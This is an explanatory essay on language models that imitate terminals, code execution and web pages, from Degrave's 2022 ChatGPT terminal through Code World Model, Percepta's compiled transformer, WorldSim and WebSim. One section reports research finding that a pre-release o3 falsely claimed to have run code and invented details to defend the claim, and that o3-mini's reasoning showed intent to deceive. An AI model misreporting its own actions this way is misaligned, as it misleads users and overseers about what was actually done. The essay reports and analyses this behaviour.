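When *CRUXEval* appeared in January 2024, the best model, GPT-4, predicted the correct output for 63% of the benchmark's functions, which are only 3 to 13 lines long. Meta released Code World Model in September 2025, after training it on recordings of more than 120 million Python functions running. Each recording alternates between a line of code and the values of the local variables, with an ellipsis for any value that hasn't changed. If Neal's loop were translated into Python, a recording of it would contain much the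 same information as the table of its four passes.

*CWM* compares several ways of getting an answer from the trained model. When the model had to give the return value immediately, it got 58.1% of the *CRUXEval* outputs right in its trace format and 66.6% when asked an ordinary question. It got 87.7% right when it wrote out the full trace, and 94.3% when it reasoned freely in English before answering, though the reasoning took 1,164 tokens on average, compared with 497 for a trace. The model's parameters were the same each time, so the gain came from the extra writing.

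When a model writes out each step, one wrong step spoils everything after it. Rahmani had Code World Model follow programs that shuffled the values of five variables up to 128 times. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 shuffles, even though it wrote down all five values after each one. Most of the errors began when the model miscopied the next line of the program, and it then worked out the values correctly from the wrong line. When Rahmani supplied the right line at each step, the model got the values right after 128 shuffles in 90% of cases.

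This is relevant to an imagined terminal, where the user supplies every command. Unlike Code World Model's traces, a terminal doesn't print the machine's full state after each command. If a command contains a loop, the model also has to keep track of the loop's lines itself.

Beck and colleagues trained models to imitate a debugger, the tool programmers use to pause a program and inspect its variables. The user can tell this "neural debugger" to run to a particular line, and it predicts the values there without writing out the steps in between. The 32-billion-parameter version predicted the next state correctly more than 90% of the time for each of the main commands, and got 83.2% of *CRUXEval*'s outputs right. That is a little below Code World Model's score with full traces but far above its score without them, so training can teach a model useful shortcuts. The neural debugger can also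 work backwards from a result to an input that might have produced it, and can handle unfinished programs that no real computer could run.

A predictor may be able to tell that a program will never finish, which nobody can establish by running it. Meta's team tested Code World Model on 230 small programs, half of which run forever. When the model answered directly, it scored 37%, worse than the 50% it would have got by always predicting that the program stops. With written reasoning, it scored 94%.

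The newest results, from October 2026, are in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, by researchers at the company Intent Computing and two American universities. They chose 371 programs, mostly solutions to programming contest problems, and gave each one a short-running and a longer-running input. The models couldn't use any tools. One program loops through a string of zeros and ones. It should print 9 when the string has five characters and 251502 when it has 1,002.

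The strongest model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 74.8% of all questions correctly with high reasoning and 25.2% with minimal reasoning. With high reasoning, it predicted the final output for 93.0% of the short runs and 77.0% of the long ones. Its accuracy fell to 65.5% when it had to give the values of several variables partway through a loop in the long runs. On one library routine that finds the minimum-cost flow through a network, it answered 6 of 120 questions correctly.

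*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* warns that length alone may not explain the drop, because a longer input also changes which parts of the program run and how large the numbers become. A correct answer doesn't prove that the model worked through the loop, since it may have recognised a well-known algorithm or found a formula that gives the result directly. Still, reasoning models from 2026 can often do what the December 2022 terminal could not, if they have enough space to reason.

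### Building a computer out of a transformer

In theory, a model that can keep writing can compute anything a general-purpose computer can. Theorists describe such a computer as a fixed set of rules plus unlimited memory. In a language model, the layers supply the rules and the transcript can supply the memory. The model can't erase earlier lines, but it can update a memory cell by writing the new value further down and always using the latest one. *Loom* (2026), which presents a transformer-based computer, cites a proof that writing text one token at a time is enough for universal computation.

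*Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) calculates how many tokens the transcript needs for a standard theoretical computer whose memory cells hold w bits each. An instruction that changes one memory cell adds 2w + 4 tokens, or 68 tokens for 32-bit cells. Attention finds the cells that the next instruction needs, and the layers carry out the operation. Giannou, Rajput and colleagues took a different approach in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023). They put the program and its memory in the input and ran the same few layers over it repeatedly, so the memory could change in place.

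These results show only that suitable parameters exist. Training on web text may not produce them, and real context windows are finite.

In March 2026, the company Percepta built a transformer whose parameters contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple instruction set into which programmers can convert C programs. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes how it adds 3 and 5. The transformer receives instructions to store 3, store 5, add them and output the result, then writes one line for each step. The lines contain the values 3, 5 and 8 and record how each step changes the number of stored values (+1, +1 and −1). The transformer adds up these changes to calculate that one value is left. Tzamos compares the process to working in a notebook where you can reread earlier lines but never alter them.

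To read memory, the transformer has to find the line that stored a value at a particular address. Each stored address j becomes a point with the coordinates (2j, −j²), and a request for address i becomes (i, 1). (At least one copy of the post drops the minus sign, but the method needs it.) Attention multiplies the matching coordinates and adds the results:

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

This is largest when j equals i, so the right address gets the highest score. An ordinary transformer would compare the request with every earlier token, which becomes very slow after millions of steps. Because Percepta's points have only two coordinates, the software can track the outermost ones and search only those. For a million points, that takes roughly 20 comparisons. Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor, and a correct solution to a famously hard Sudoku in under three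 minutes.

This transformer does run programs, and the timing argument confirms it. Every instruction adds tokens, so a program that does more work takes longer, as it did on Degrave's laptop. But the transformer is very different from ChatGPT. It has seven layers and represents each token with 36 numbers, compared with 6,144 in Code World Model. Percepta generated the transformer's parameters with a compiler, a program that translates instructions into another form, rather than by training. The result shows that a transformer can be a computer, but it isn't evidence that a transformer trained on text contains an interpreter.

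Others have since put similar machinery inside ordinary language models. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists QwenPU and Qwenputer, which added a processor to the parameters of a Qwen3.5 model, and qwenFS, which added a file system.

### Real sandboxes and invented runs

Chat products now usually execute code outside the model. In Tzamos's example, a model writes `python -c "print(3+5)"`. The surrounding software stops the model, runs the command on an isolated computer called a sandbox, and adds the result, 8, to the transcript before the model continues writing. With such a tool, Degrave's primes program would take as long as the sandbox needed to run it. OpenAI (2025) says its o3 model uses Python and web browsing during its reasoning.

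Prediction is still useful when a sandbox is available. In one example from the *CWM* report, Code World Model writes a program to solve a problem, predicts what the program should print for several inputs, and then runs it to compare. In a chat, however, predicted output looks the same as output from the sandbox unless the product shows which commands it ran.

Some models have claimed to run code when they had no way to run it. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published by the research lab Transluce in April 2025, describes an early version of o3 that had no code tool. The model repeatedly told users that it had run Python programs, and in one conversation it said it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT. When users challenged these claims, it often invented more details to defend them. The released o3 could run Python, so it no longer needed to make up program runs, though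 it still could.

The invented output is the same kind of text that ChatGPT gave Neal, but Neal had asked it to pretend, while these users wanted to know what had happened. Ordinary text prediction may account for some of the false claims, because people who post a program's output online have usually run the program and often say so.

Halstead and Westover argue that some cases are worse because the model intends to deceive. They asked o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, for the result of a piece of code and told it to carry out the algorithm exactly as written. In their view, when a model answers directly, the answer alone doesn't show whether a false claim is a hallucination, an attempt to please the user or a deliberate deception. A reasoning model writes out its thinking first, and they report that on difficult requests like this one, the reasoning frequently shows an intention to deceive.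 They suggest that OpenAI's method of safety training may be responsible, but also propose other explanations and experiments to distinguish between them.

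## The imagined internet and the ChatGPT found on it

After finding that his machine had no GPU, Degrave checked whether it had an internet connection. It seemed to, so he looked up a software version, opened a web page and asked a chatbot a question. ChatGPT couldn't reach the internet in December 2022, so it was writing the replies of every distant computer as well as those of the Linux machine. Degrave called this invented network the "alt-internet". LangChain's rerun, which used another OpenAI model, shows the details most clearly.

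### From a ping to a web page

The connection test was `ping bbc.com`, which sends small packets of data to another computer and times the replies. In the rerun, the BBC appeared to answer from 151.101.65.81. That address is plausible, because it is in a range belonging to Fastly, a company that delivers pages for large websites. The timings are implausible, because all three replies took exactly 14.945 milliseconds, and the summary gives their spread as 0.000. LangChain had set the temperature to zero, so the model always wrote the most probable token, and after the first 14.945 the most probable figure was apparently 14.945 again. The layout is also closer to what a Mac prints than to the usual Linux version, and a real `ping` would have continued until someone stopped it.

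Degrave next entered a command to get the latest version number of PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, from GitHub, where many programmers publish their code. The command combines three programs: `curl` fetches GitHub's record of the release, `jq` picks out the release's name, and `sed` deletes everything except digits, dots and hyphens, so that `v1.12.1` becomes `1.12.1`. The record is long, but a real machine would display only the version number, so the model could skip the record and write just a few characters. ChatGPT gave Degrave 1.12.1, and the model in LangChain's rerun gave 1.8.1.

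Degrave then tried Lynx, a browser that shows only text. In the rerun, Lynx opened the careers page of DeepMind, his employer. The model wrote the heading "DeepMind Careers" and three short paragraphs of recruitment prose, including the company's real slogan about solving intelligence. It ended by inviting the reader to explore the current openings, but the page listed no openings and had no links.

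The next command requested `https://chat.openai.com/chat` with `curl`, which prints a page's source code instead of its readable text. The model switched to source code and wrote the title "OpenAI Chat", a welcome, and an instruction to type a message in "the box below", although the code contains no box.

### What settles the content of an invented page

In the formula from the 2022 terminal, p(o | c, h, a), the history h determines the contents of `jokes.txt` because the user has just written that file. Nobody has opened the careers page yet, so h leaves a vast number of possible versions of it. The model has to narrow them down using the address, which is part of the command a, and what it learned in training.

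The model can infer much of the page from its address. `deepmind.com` identifies the company and `careers` identifies the kind of page. Careers pages nearly always welcome the reader, describe a mission and end by asking for applications, so the model can produce all of that even if DeepMind's page wasn't in its training data. It can also include specific details it has memorized, such as the slogan. The output also depends on the session, since the choice between `lynx` and `curl` determined whether the model wrote prose or code.

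Once the model has printed a page, the page is in the transcript, so a second request for it should give the same text, as with a file. But a news site's front page may have changed in ten minutes, though an article from last year shouldn't have. This makes errors on the imagined internet harder to prove than errors on the imagined disk, at least from contradictions within the session. Comparing the page with the real one at the same address is a stricter test, which the careers page could fail even if it stayed consistent within the session.

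Whether the machine had a connection also sometimes depended on the session. Another person who answered the forum question that prompted Neal's transcript got the basic commands to work, but not the internet. This user's girlfriend had the same trouble until she tried "manually looking up the IP for the domain name" and connecting to that address instead of the name.

On a real computer this is a sensible repair. Computers reach each other by numeric IP addresses, so typing the number bypasses a broken service for translating names into numbers. ChatGPT had no such service. The failed attempts in the transcript made further failures likely. A successful lookup then gave the model text in which the network responded and the user had found the fault, and in most written accounts of such a repair the connection works next. The forum answer doesn't include the session itself, so the change could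 also be due to chance in the sampling.

### The PyTorch puzzle

Degrave found the version number remarkable because PyTorch 1.12.1 came out on 5 August 2022, and he thought ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021. Hackaday took the number as a sign that the model had been trained that summer.

The dates rule out a real lookup. PyTorch (2022) announced version 1.13 on 28 October, so GitHub would have returned 1.13.0 in December. So either ChatGPT had seen text from after 5 August, or it made up a number that happened to match a real release.

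OpenAI (2022) wrote in ChatGPT's launch post that it had built ChatGPT from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that "finished training in early 2022". The main training therefore ended months before PyTorch 1.12.1 was released, which counts against Hackaday's reading. But OpenAI then trained the model further, using sample conversations in which people played both the user and the assistant, and people's rankings of the model's replies. The post doesn't date this work. If some of it took place between 5 August and 28 October, when 1.12.1 was the newest release, a trainer helping an imaginary user install PyTorch could easily have typed that number. This is the best argument for later data, but it requires the model to have picked up the number from what was probably a handful of mentions.

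The September 2021 date is also less certain than it looks. Users of OpenAI's forum still gave it for GPT-3.5 two years later, in a thread called *New knowledge cutoff date*, but part of that thread is about text that OpenAI gave the model about itself. Even when a company states a cutoff, the data may include a little later material.

The first evidence for extrapolation is PyTorch's regular release schedule. Version 1.7 came out in October 2020, 1.8 in March 2021 and 1.9 in June 2021, or about one every four months. Continuing at that pace to December 2022 gives 1.13, which was the correct version, and stopping one short gives 1.12. Versions 1.7 and 1.8 had each had a follow-up ending in .1, and the string "1.12.1" was familiar from other software, including the Python library NumPy. Other answers would also have surprised Degrave just as much. According to PyTorch's list of releases, 1.11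 and 1.12 also appeared in 2022. A guess slightly above the last version in the model's training data therefore had a good chance of matching a real one.

To extrapolate to the right year, ChatGPT needed to know roughly what the date was. Neal's session on 4 December suggests that it did. His file listings dated the files `Dec 4`, and when he typed `cal`, ChatGPT's help message used February 2022 as an example. A model with no information about the date would be unlikely to get the day right. The information probably came from hidden text that OpenAI puts before the conversation. Users in a 2023 forum thread, *ChatGPT is able to tell the time. Dont fix, this is cool*, explained that this text states what ChatGPT is, its knowledge cutoff and the current date. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the date through the API and found that OpenAI was still supplying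 it in August 2025.

The instructions in LangChain's rerun contained no date, but the model had invented one, 15 May 2021, in its report on the graphics card two commands earlier. That report was still in the history when the model gave PyTorch's version as 1.8.1. PyTorch's developers released 1.8.1 in March 2021 and 1.9 in June, so the answer was correct for the invented date. ChatGPT, which seems to have had a date in December 2022, answered with a version from 2022. Both answers are what one would expect if the models fitted the version to the date, but these are two sessions with different models, and 1.8.1 might simply have been the version LangChain's model knew best.

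Repeating Degrave's lookup a few hundred times with different dates in the hidden text would be a much better test. If the model extrapolates, the PyTorch version should climb as the date moves from 2021 to 2024. If it has memorized 1.12.1 as the latest release, that number should keep coming up. In December 2023, Willison (2023) quoted a test with this design on a different question, whether GPT-4 Turbo writes shorter answers in winter. The tester sent one coding request 477 times with a May date and 477 times with a December date. The average length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December.

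Another test is to ask the model what 1.12.1 changed. Among other things, it fixed a fault that had broken Wav2Vec2, a speech recognition model, which nobody could infer from the version numbers. If ChatGPT had described the fix without hints, its training data must have included it. OpenAI could also have searched the model's training data for the version number. OpenAI has since replaced the model that Degrave used, so outsiders can no longer run the first two tests on it. The surviving evidence, mainly the dates in Neal's listings, makes extrapolation the likelier explanation.

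### The Assistant at chat.openai.com

In his last experiments, which concerned ChatGPT itself, Degrave fetched `https://chat.openai.com/chat`, the real address of the service he was using. He found a page about a large language model named Assistant, trained by OpenAI, with a chatbox for sending it messages. ChatGPT also called itself Assistant in ordinary conversation, and Degrave wondered whether it had guessed that the address was its own.

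He then used `curl` to send the page the message "What is artificial intelligence?" as a line of JSON, a plain-text format for labelled data. In the rerun, the answer came back in the same format under the label "response". OpenAI's real server would have rejected Degrave's command, because ChatGPT required an account and the command included no login. The model instead produced the output the command was evidently meant to get, as it had with the broken Docker script.

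Degrave concluded that ChatGPT understood that a language model like itself might be found at this address, and that it correctly inferred it should answer as it normally would. Hackaday similarly wrote that ChatGPT seemed able to "find itself". Willison's link post more carefully described the requests as going to imagined versions of ChatGPT.

ChatGPT can't have read the page, because the service and its name were both introduced long after the main training was over. But OpenAI and GPT-3 were already well known by September 2021, and anyone who had heard of both and saw the word "chat" in front of `openai.com` would expect to find a chatbot there.

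The description of the chatbot has an even simpler source. The hidden text that users recovered from ChatGPT in early 2023 began with the statement that Assistant was a large language model trained by OpenAI, and LangChain's imitation of ChatGPT opens with the same sentence. If ChatGPT's hidden text already began this way in December, the words on Degrave's page were in the transcript before Degrave typed anything. ChatGPT had also learned them in training. In the launch post, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT "overuses certain phrases", such as the reminder that it is a language model trained by OpenAI.

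In the rerun, the model's context included this sentence, but the model didn't use it for the page. It wrote about "OpenAI Chat", a platform for talking to the company's AI models, and didn't mention an Assistant. The name looks like the two halves of the address in reverse order. So the model can write a plausible page for `chat.openai.com` without identifying the chatbot there as itself.

The Assistant's answer doesn't show that it did, either. The rerun's definition of artificial intelligence, "the simulation of human intelligence processes by machines", had circulated on the web for years. ChatGPT would have drawn on the same knowledge whether it was answering as a search engine, an encyclopedia or a professor's home page. Because it had only one set of parameters, the inner chatbot was bound to resemble the outer one.

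So the page is good evidence that ChatGPT could combine facts about OpenAI with a written description of itself that OpenAI had supplied. Stronger self-knowledge would require the model to treat this address differently from similar ones. One could test this by also requesting `chat.deepmind.com`. If that page offered a large language model named Assistant trained by DeepMind, ChatGPT would be filling in a template. Repeating the original request without the hidden text would show how much of the OpenAI page came from that text.

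Degrave finished by posting his original seven-sentence prompt to the imagined Assistant, which gave him a second virtual machine inside the chatbot inside the first one. In the rerun, the inner terminal responded to `pwd` with `/current/working/directory`, which describes a path instead of giving one. The model still put the output in a code block, as the prompt required, even though the block had to fit into a line of JSON.

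Nesting real virtual machines takes more computing power, because each one has to carry out the work of the one inside it. Nesting imagined ones takes a few more tokens for the longer commands and the JSON, because one model is still continuing one transcript and the inner machine is a passage of text within it. The practical difficulty is keeping the machines separate. If both have a `notes.txt`, the model has to infer which one each command refers to.

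A strictly faithful inner machine would also be useless, because Degrave's command sent a single message without the earlier chat that ChatGPT's memory depends on. A real chatbot receiving a second such command would have no record of the Linux terminal. The imagined one could still continue the session, because the outer transcript contains the earlier exchange. LangChain's session stops after the first `pwd`, so it doesn't show whether the model would have done so.

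The trick also worked without OpenAI's web address. Another user had ChatGPT imitate a Python notebook, loaded GPT inside it, and then got that GPT to imitate the software that runs GPT.

### Articles that nobody wrote

Degrave knew that his internet was imaginary, but many other users pasted a real address into ChatGPT, asked for a summary, and believed the result. Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT couldn’t access the internet*, gives the example of a Microsoft page about the Intel processors that Windows 11 supports. ChatGPT responded with a list of processors, as though it had read the page. It is hard to tell that it hadn't, because the address describes the page's contents almost exactly and a list from memory could be largely right.

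Willison tested this in March 2023 with four made-up addresses at the technology news site Ars Technica. None of them led to an article.

| Date in the address | Headline in the address | ChatGPT's reply |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Taylor Swift is secretly a panda | Refused: the article is fictional |
| March 2023 | Taylor Swift discovers new breed of panda | Refused: not based on real events |
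| March 2023 | Taylor Swift argues for science education | Refused: an article from the future |
| March 2021 | Taylor Swift argues for science education | A detailed summary |

The last two addresses differ by one digit. With 2021 in the address, ChatGPT described a tweet by Swift marking a science teachers' conference and added that she had supported the March for Science in 2017. A program that fetched pages would have found all four missing. ChatGPT had only the addresses, and its answers depended on whether each one sounded like a real article.

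The refusals made the deception worse, because a user who sees a tool reject a silly address will naturally assume that it checked. Willison admits that after the first two refusals he briefly wondered whether OpenAI had enabled ChatGPT to fetch pages after all.

The third reply also complicates the PyTorch puzzle. Willison ran the test in March 2023, and users who recovered the hidden text that month found the current date in it. ChatGPT still treated that month as the future, so it evidently didn't always use the date. If it extrapolated PyTorch's version from the date in December, it used the date better then than it did in Willison's test.

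Willison repeated the 2021 request with the newly available GPT-4. It described the article as an opinion piece that Swift herself had written for Ars Technica, about climate change, pandemics and artificial intelligence. The two models' answers matched on everything in the address (the singer, the cause, the site and the date) but differed on what had happened. GPT-4 refused to read the Microsoft page, correctly explaining that it couldn't access live websites, but gave no such warning about the Swift article. Willison couldn't find a pattern in its refusals.

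In another test, he gave ChatGPT the address of a Google document. These addresses normally contain a long string of random characters, so ChatGPT had no useful words to work from, and it didn't invent any contents. It replied that it couldn't access the link and asked for a "publicly accessible" one. The document was already public, so even this refusal gave the false impression that a different link would work.

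Anthropic had the same problem with its own assistant, Claude. In mid-March 2024, it added a line to Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, according to a remark by Anthropic's Alex Albert that Willison (2024) reposted. The line begins "It cannot open URLs, links, or videos". If the user seems to expect otherwise, Claude is supposed to clear up the misunderstanding and ask for the text itself. Claude can still invent pages just as well, which is all a model has to do in WebSim. The line changes the likely reply because the transcript now includes the fact that Claude cannot open links, whereas an address alone would suggest that there was a page to summarize.

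### When a real browser finds nothing

When a chatbot can browse the real web, the article or error it gets back goes into the transcript, as a sandbox's output does. The model can still ignore an error, but it no longer has to judge from the address whether the page exists.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot was an early example. In 2023 it could read copies of pages stored by Bing's search engine, but it made no live requests. When Willison gave it the invented 2021 address, it searched for the words in the address and reported that the article was "not available". It still offered a summary from other sources, saying that Swift had an honorary doctorate and had filled an album with references to nature. The summary was barely relevant, but readers could tell that it did not come from the article.

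OpenAI began testing browsing in ChatGPT a few weeks after Willison's experiment. That version showed when it had finished browsing and which page it had opened. According to LIMSWiki, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Search between October and December 2024. Current chatbots with browsing work the same way, and when a fetch fails, they usually report it and search elsewhere or ask the user to paste the text. They can still go wrong if the model answers without calling the browser or answers from memory after an error. When Willison updated his article in August 2024 to say that ChatGPT could now browse, he cautioned that other tools might still pretend to.

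The test he recommended still works. The user takes an address that the tool appears to have read, adds words so that the address no longer leads anywhere, and asks for a summary again.

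## WorldSim and WebSim

In March 2024, Anthropic told Claude to admit that it couldn't open links. The same month, Karan Malhotra was using Claude 3 Opus to invent files and programs on purpose. Nous Research dates Malhotra's WorldSim prompt to 15 March and the product built on it, a "CLI simulator", to 23 March. A CLI, or command-line interface, is any screen that takes typed commands, such as a Linux terminal. WebSim followed within a few weeks and simulated a web browser instead of a terminal. ChatGPT had misled people in 2023 by summarizing articles that didn't exist, whereas WebSim's users typed in addresses that led nowhere to see what the model would make up.

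### A prompt that sets a mood

Amanda Askell of Anthropic had published Claude 3's standard system prompt, and Malhotra noticed that it describes "the assistant" in the third person instead of addressing it as "you". In the talk Latent Space recorded, he took this as a sign that Askell had in mind the simulator idea, in which the assistant is one character the model can play.

Malhotra's own prompt copies the grammar. In it, the assistant is "in a CLI mood today" and the human is dealing with the simulator directly. Capital letters, punctuation and even meaning are optional, but "hyperstition", a word for beliefs that help make themselves true, is necessary. Malhotra described much of this as a way to loosen the model up, and said that the word "mood" was oddly effective.

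The rest of the prompt sets up the terminal. Malhotra put labelled tags around each command, because Claude's training had made it good at handling them, and began with a remote login to a machine named `anthropic` as the user `simulator`. Degrave's prompt had set rules for the form of the replies but did not describe the machine. Malhotra's prompt has almost no such rules, but its mention of truths speaking through the terminal suggests a particular kind of story.

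That story soon appeared in the simulated files. The programmer tmc (2024) published *worldsim*, a small program for starting such sessions, along with a sample session. The sample's `Documents` folder contains `classified_data`, `experiment_logs` and a README file. The README has a welcome, in capital letters, to a reality simulator, and ends with a call to hack the simulation and ascend to the godhead. Earlier sessions based on Degrave's prompt had produced folders called `Desktop` and `Videos`.

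### A program made from its file name

On 19 March, eggsyntax (2024) posted the prompt in *Claude worldsim (sysprompt)*, along with the opening session that Malhotra walks through in his talk. Malhotra typed five commands. After each one, the model wrote the computer's reply, then typed further commands and answered those too. The table leaves out the places where the model only repeated what he had typed.

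| Malhotra's command | Commands the model added | What turned up |
|---|---|---|
| `cd ..` | `ls`, `ls -a` | Four ordinary folders and some settings files |
| `cd ..` | `ls`, `cd ..`, `ls` | The top level of the disk |
| `cd ..` | `ls`, `sudo su`, `ls -a` | A hidden folder, `.hidden_truths` |
| `cd sys/companies` | `ls`, `cd anthropic`, `ls -a`, `cd .classified`, `ls` | `constitution.txt`, `god_mode.py`, `world_sim.exe` |
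| `run world_sim.exe` | `help`, `set consciousness on`, `create universe` | A new universe |

The disk is consistent as far as Malhotra explores it. The model lists the top level twice with the same 20 names. Malhotra's third `cd ..`, a command that moves up one folder, is entered at the top level, and the model correctly leaves the current folder unchanged. Even `.hidden_truths` doesn't contradict the earlier listings, because plain `ls` leaves out names that begin with a dot.

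Malhotra's fourth command, a `cd`, would have printed an error on a real Linux machine, because the operating system fills `/sys` with information about hardware and drivers and there is no `companies` folder in it. The model treated the folder as real and filled it with Apple, Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. The fifth command should have failed too, because `run` isn't a standard shell command and `.exe` marks a Windows program. Someone on Twitter had told Malhotra that you don't run an `.exe` on Linux, and he replied in the talk that he was a prompt engineer and it was working.

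Before he ran `world_sim.exe`, the transcript contained nothing about the program except its name and folder. The model printed a start-up sequence with a countdown to the Big Bang. The help screen then listed seven commands: create an entity, destroy an entity, set a parameter, move the simulation forward, ask about an entity, reset everything, and exit. All of this follows from the program's name and common programming conventions. A world simulator needs things in it and a way to make time pass, and most interactive programs have a help screen and an exit command.

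Mulligan's imaginary Emacs functions also got their behaviour from their names, but a function called `generate-fib-sequence` has a correct result. There is no real `world_sim.exe` for the simulated one to match, so it can only go wrong by contradicting what it has already printed.

Malhotra warned that anyone who started a new session would probably get a program with different commands. He wanted other people to have his version, so he shared his session as well as the prompt. A user who loads both gives the model a transcript in which `world_sim.exe` is already running and has printed its help screen, and the model continues from there.

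When he first saw the file, he took it for the simulator behind the assistant, "or at least some, some face of it". But the model, asked to fill a classified folder at Anthropic, may have taken the name from earlier in the transcript. The prompt had introduced a simulator, and after the login each command line began with `simulator@anthropic` until the model switched to the administrator's account with `sudo su`.

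### The model types the user's commands

The model typed 16 commands in this session, more than three times as many as Malhotra. Degrave had forbidden ChatGPT to type its own commands, but Malhotra's prompt contains no such rule. Chat software labels a whole reply as the assistant's, even when it holds several commands and their outputs. The model put its own commands in the same tags as Malhotra's. It also got past the password check for `sudo su` by adding a stage direction in which "you" enter the secret password.

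Malhotra's explanation was that Claude could predict him pretty well and had worked out that he wanted to see something. The evidence from the session is mixed. He ran the program that the model's commands had uncovered, but he ignored `.hidden_truths`, which the model had just produced without being asked, and went looking for a folder of companies.

A simulated computer is also easier to keep consistent when the model chooses the commands itself. Twelve of the 16 commands are `ls` or `cd`, which mostly required the model to invent new names. None of the 16 changes a file and then checks the result, the kind of request that had caused ChatGPT so much trouble in Neal's session.

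The sessions people published had usually gone well, too. Malhotra used an interface that let him go back a turn after a refusal, or save a conversation when he got just what he wanted. Going back is simple because an imagined computer exists only in the transcript, so removing the last reply also removes every folder and program it introduced.

### Twitter before humans

In the live part of his talk, Malhotra used the program's `create` command to add Twitter to the new universe. The output listed the launch of the fail whale, the cartoon Twitter used to show when it was overloaded, and a high potential for echo chambers. As he moved the simulation forward, humans had appeared by 100,000 steps, living in caves and beginning to join Twitter. Somebody posted the first tweet, and flame wars broke out immediately. Malhotra remarked that the site had existed for 4.5 billion years before anyone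 used it.

He blamed himself for not having said when Twitter should begin. In the transcript, someone creates Twitter just after the Big Bang, but in everything the model had learned about the world, tweets come from people. The model reconciled the two by leaving Twitter empty until people evolved. This is absurd as history, but it follows the commands more faithfully than moving the launch to 2006 would have.

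Simulating time took the model little computation, as did running programs in Degrave's terminal. The model wrote a few lines describing the final state, and would have done the same for ten steps or ten million. When Malhotra then queried Elon Musk's account, he told the audience not to expect the numbers to be right.

### From an address to a page

Rob Haisfield and Sean Lee met through Malhotra and built the first version of WebSim at a hackathon. They wanted to simulate a world in a browser instead of a command line. Starholder's essay *20 Minutes into the Future with Websim* (late April 2024) described WebSim when it was less than a month old. After logging in, the user saw a virtual browser inside the real one and typed an address into its address bar.

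WebSim passed the address to Claude, which wrote a matching page in HTML, the language used to describe a page's contents to a browser. Real web servers also send HTML, so the user's browser could display the invented page like any other. When Degrave opened a page in Lynx, ChatGPT had to imitate both the server and the way Lynx would lay out the text, whereas WebSim's model only has to imitate the server.

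When someone clicks a link, WebSim asks the model for a page to match the new address, so the page doesn't have to exist beforehand. It handles forms similarly, intercepting what the user submits and having the model write the reply. In one early demo described by Latent Space, people "logged in" to an imaginary version of Elon Musk's Gmail, which had no real account to check a password against, and read the emails there.

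"There's no 404s, everything exists," Haisfield said in his talk, referring to the error code for a missing page. Addresses in WebSim can also contain settings that nobody has programmed. On the real web, an ending such as `?year=2024` passes a value to the server, which has an effect only if somebody wrote code to read it. In WebSim, naming a setting can be enough to make it work, as naming `world_sim.exe` was for that program. When Haisfield added `year=2035` to an imaginary page for OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many language models, he got a list of the models it would offer in 2035.

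In a longer session, he explored a Wikipedia from a universe where octopuses, not humans, were sapient. He asked for a table of techniques an octopus would use to operate a computer. Then he added `secrets=revealed` to the address and compared the new page with the normal one. The model changed the styling a little and added text, sometimes in the same colour as the background so the reader had to search for it.

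Users could also write plain English in the address bar. Starholder pasted in the whole essay up to that point, and WebSim returned a page that looked much like the one hosting the essay. Haisfield preferred web addresses, partly because he thought they increased the "immersion" for Claude. The term is loose, but an address does carry information that a bare request lacks, because it implies a site with an owner, a style and other pages.

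WebSim could keep the pages it generated, so a user could return to one, change it or have the model write it again. But Haisfield explained that anyone else who typed the same address into their own account would get something entirely new. To show somebody a particular page, a user had to copy a separate link to the stored version. BGR's *Mind-Blowing AI Instantly Makes Artificial Web Pages From Anything You Type*, a trial of a slightly later version, found that even within one account, the address didn't always change to match each new page as it was supposed to.

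### What is invented and what runs

Web pages can contain programs, usually in a language called JavaScript, and the browser runs these on the user's own machine. Haisfield and Lee soon allowed WebSim's pages to do the same. From then on, a page could mix invented material with working software:

| Part of a WebSim page | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Text, names and prices | The model writes them |
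| The server's reply to a form | The model writes it when the user submits the form |
| The page behind a link | The model writes it when the user clicks |
| Layout on the screen | The user's browser works it out |
| JavaScript | The model writes it, and the browser runs it |
| Published software libraries | The browser downloads them from the real internet |

Haisfield's own slides contained an example of the last kind. He had made them in WebSim and told it to use reveal.js, a free library for slide shows. A page that uses the library has to give the address of a server that holds a copy. The model supplied an address from memory, and Haisfield said it had "hallucinated the correct" one. Most addresses on an imagined web can be anything, but a browser had to fetch the library from this one, so a wrong character could have left him without slides.

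Dylan Field, who co-founded Figma, a program for designing screens and graphics, had posted a WebSim version of it. Haisfield said that originally "it couldn't do anything". The model had reproduced the look of a design program but hadn't written the code to make it work.

A user called Neil improved it in steps. He first got it to draw rectangles, which kept disappearing. He then asked for a working canvas, the part of a web page where JavaScript can draw, and for familiar drawing tools on the left. His final version looked like Windows 95. Haisfield drew on it during the talk and saved the drawing as an image file on his computer.

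By that stage the browser stored the rectangles' positions in memory and redrew them by fixed rules, so they would stay put however long the session went on. The model had no part in this once it had written the code. It could still have made a mistake in the code, as it evidently did when the rectangles vanished, but the program would then fail in the same way each time, and Neil could ask for a fix.

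In *I spent an evening on a fictitious web*, Paul Kinlan, who leads developer relations for Google's Chrome browser, reports more working tools. He needed to arrange a meeting between New York and Mountain View, so he had WebSim copy a time-zone website. He also made a globe that displayed the populations of major cities. He was amazed that whole sites, games and apps worked. That is good evidence that their code ran, but much weaker evidence that the information they displayed was accurate. A working globe can still show the wrong population for a city, and Kinlan doesn't mention checking the figures.

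One visitor at Haisfield's talk had seen WebSim request permission to use a device's motion sensor. A browser shows this request when a page's code tries to access the sensor, and the sensor would have been real. WebSim's invented pages could therefore have real effects, whereas Degrave's terminal could only describe them.

### A hyper-realistic cat

Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist then at Liquid AI, told Latent Space about a WebSim page he particularly liked. It imitated the sites that show a computer-generated photograph of a cat that doesn't exist. Claude could write text but couldn't produce a photograph, so it wrote a vector graphic, a set of written instructions for drawing lines and shapes. The result was a big square with a face in it, next to a statement that an AI had generated the hyper-realistic cat.

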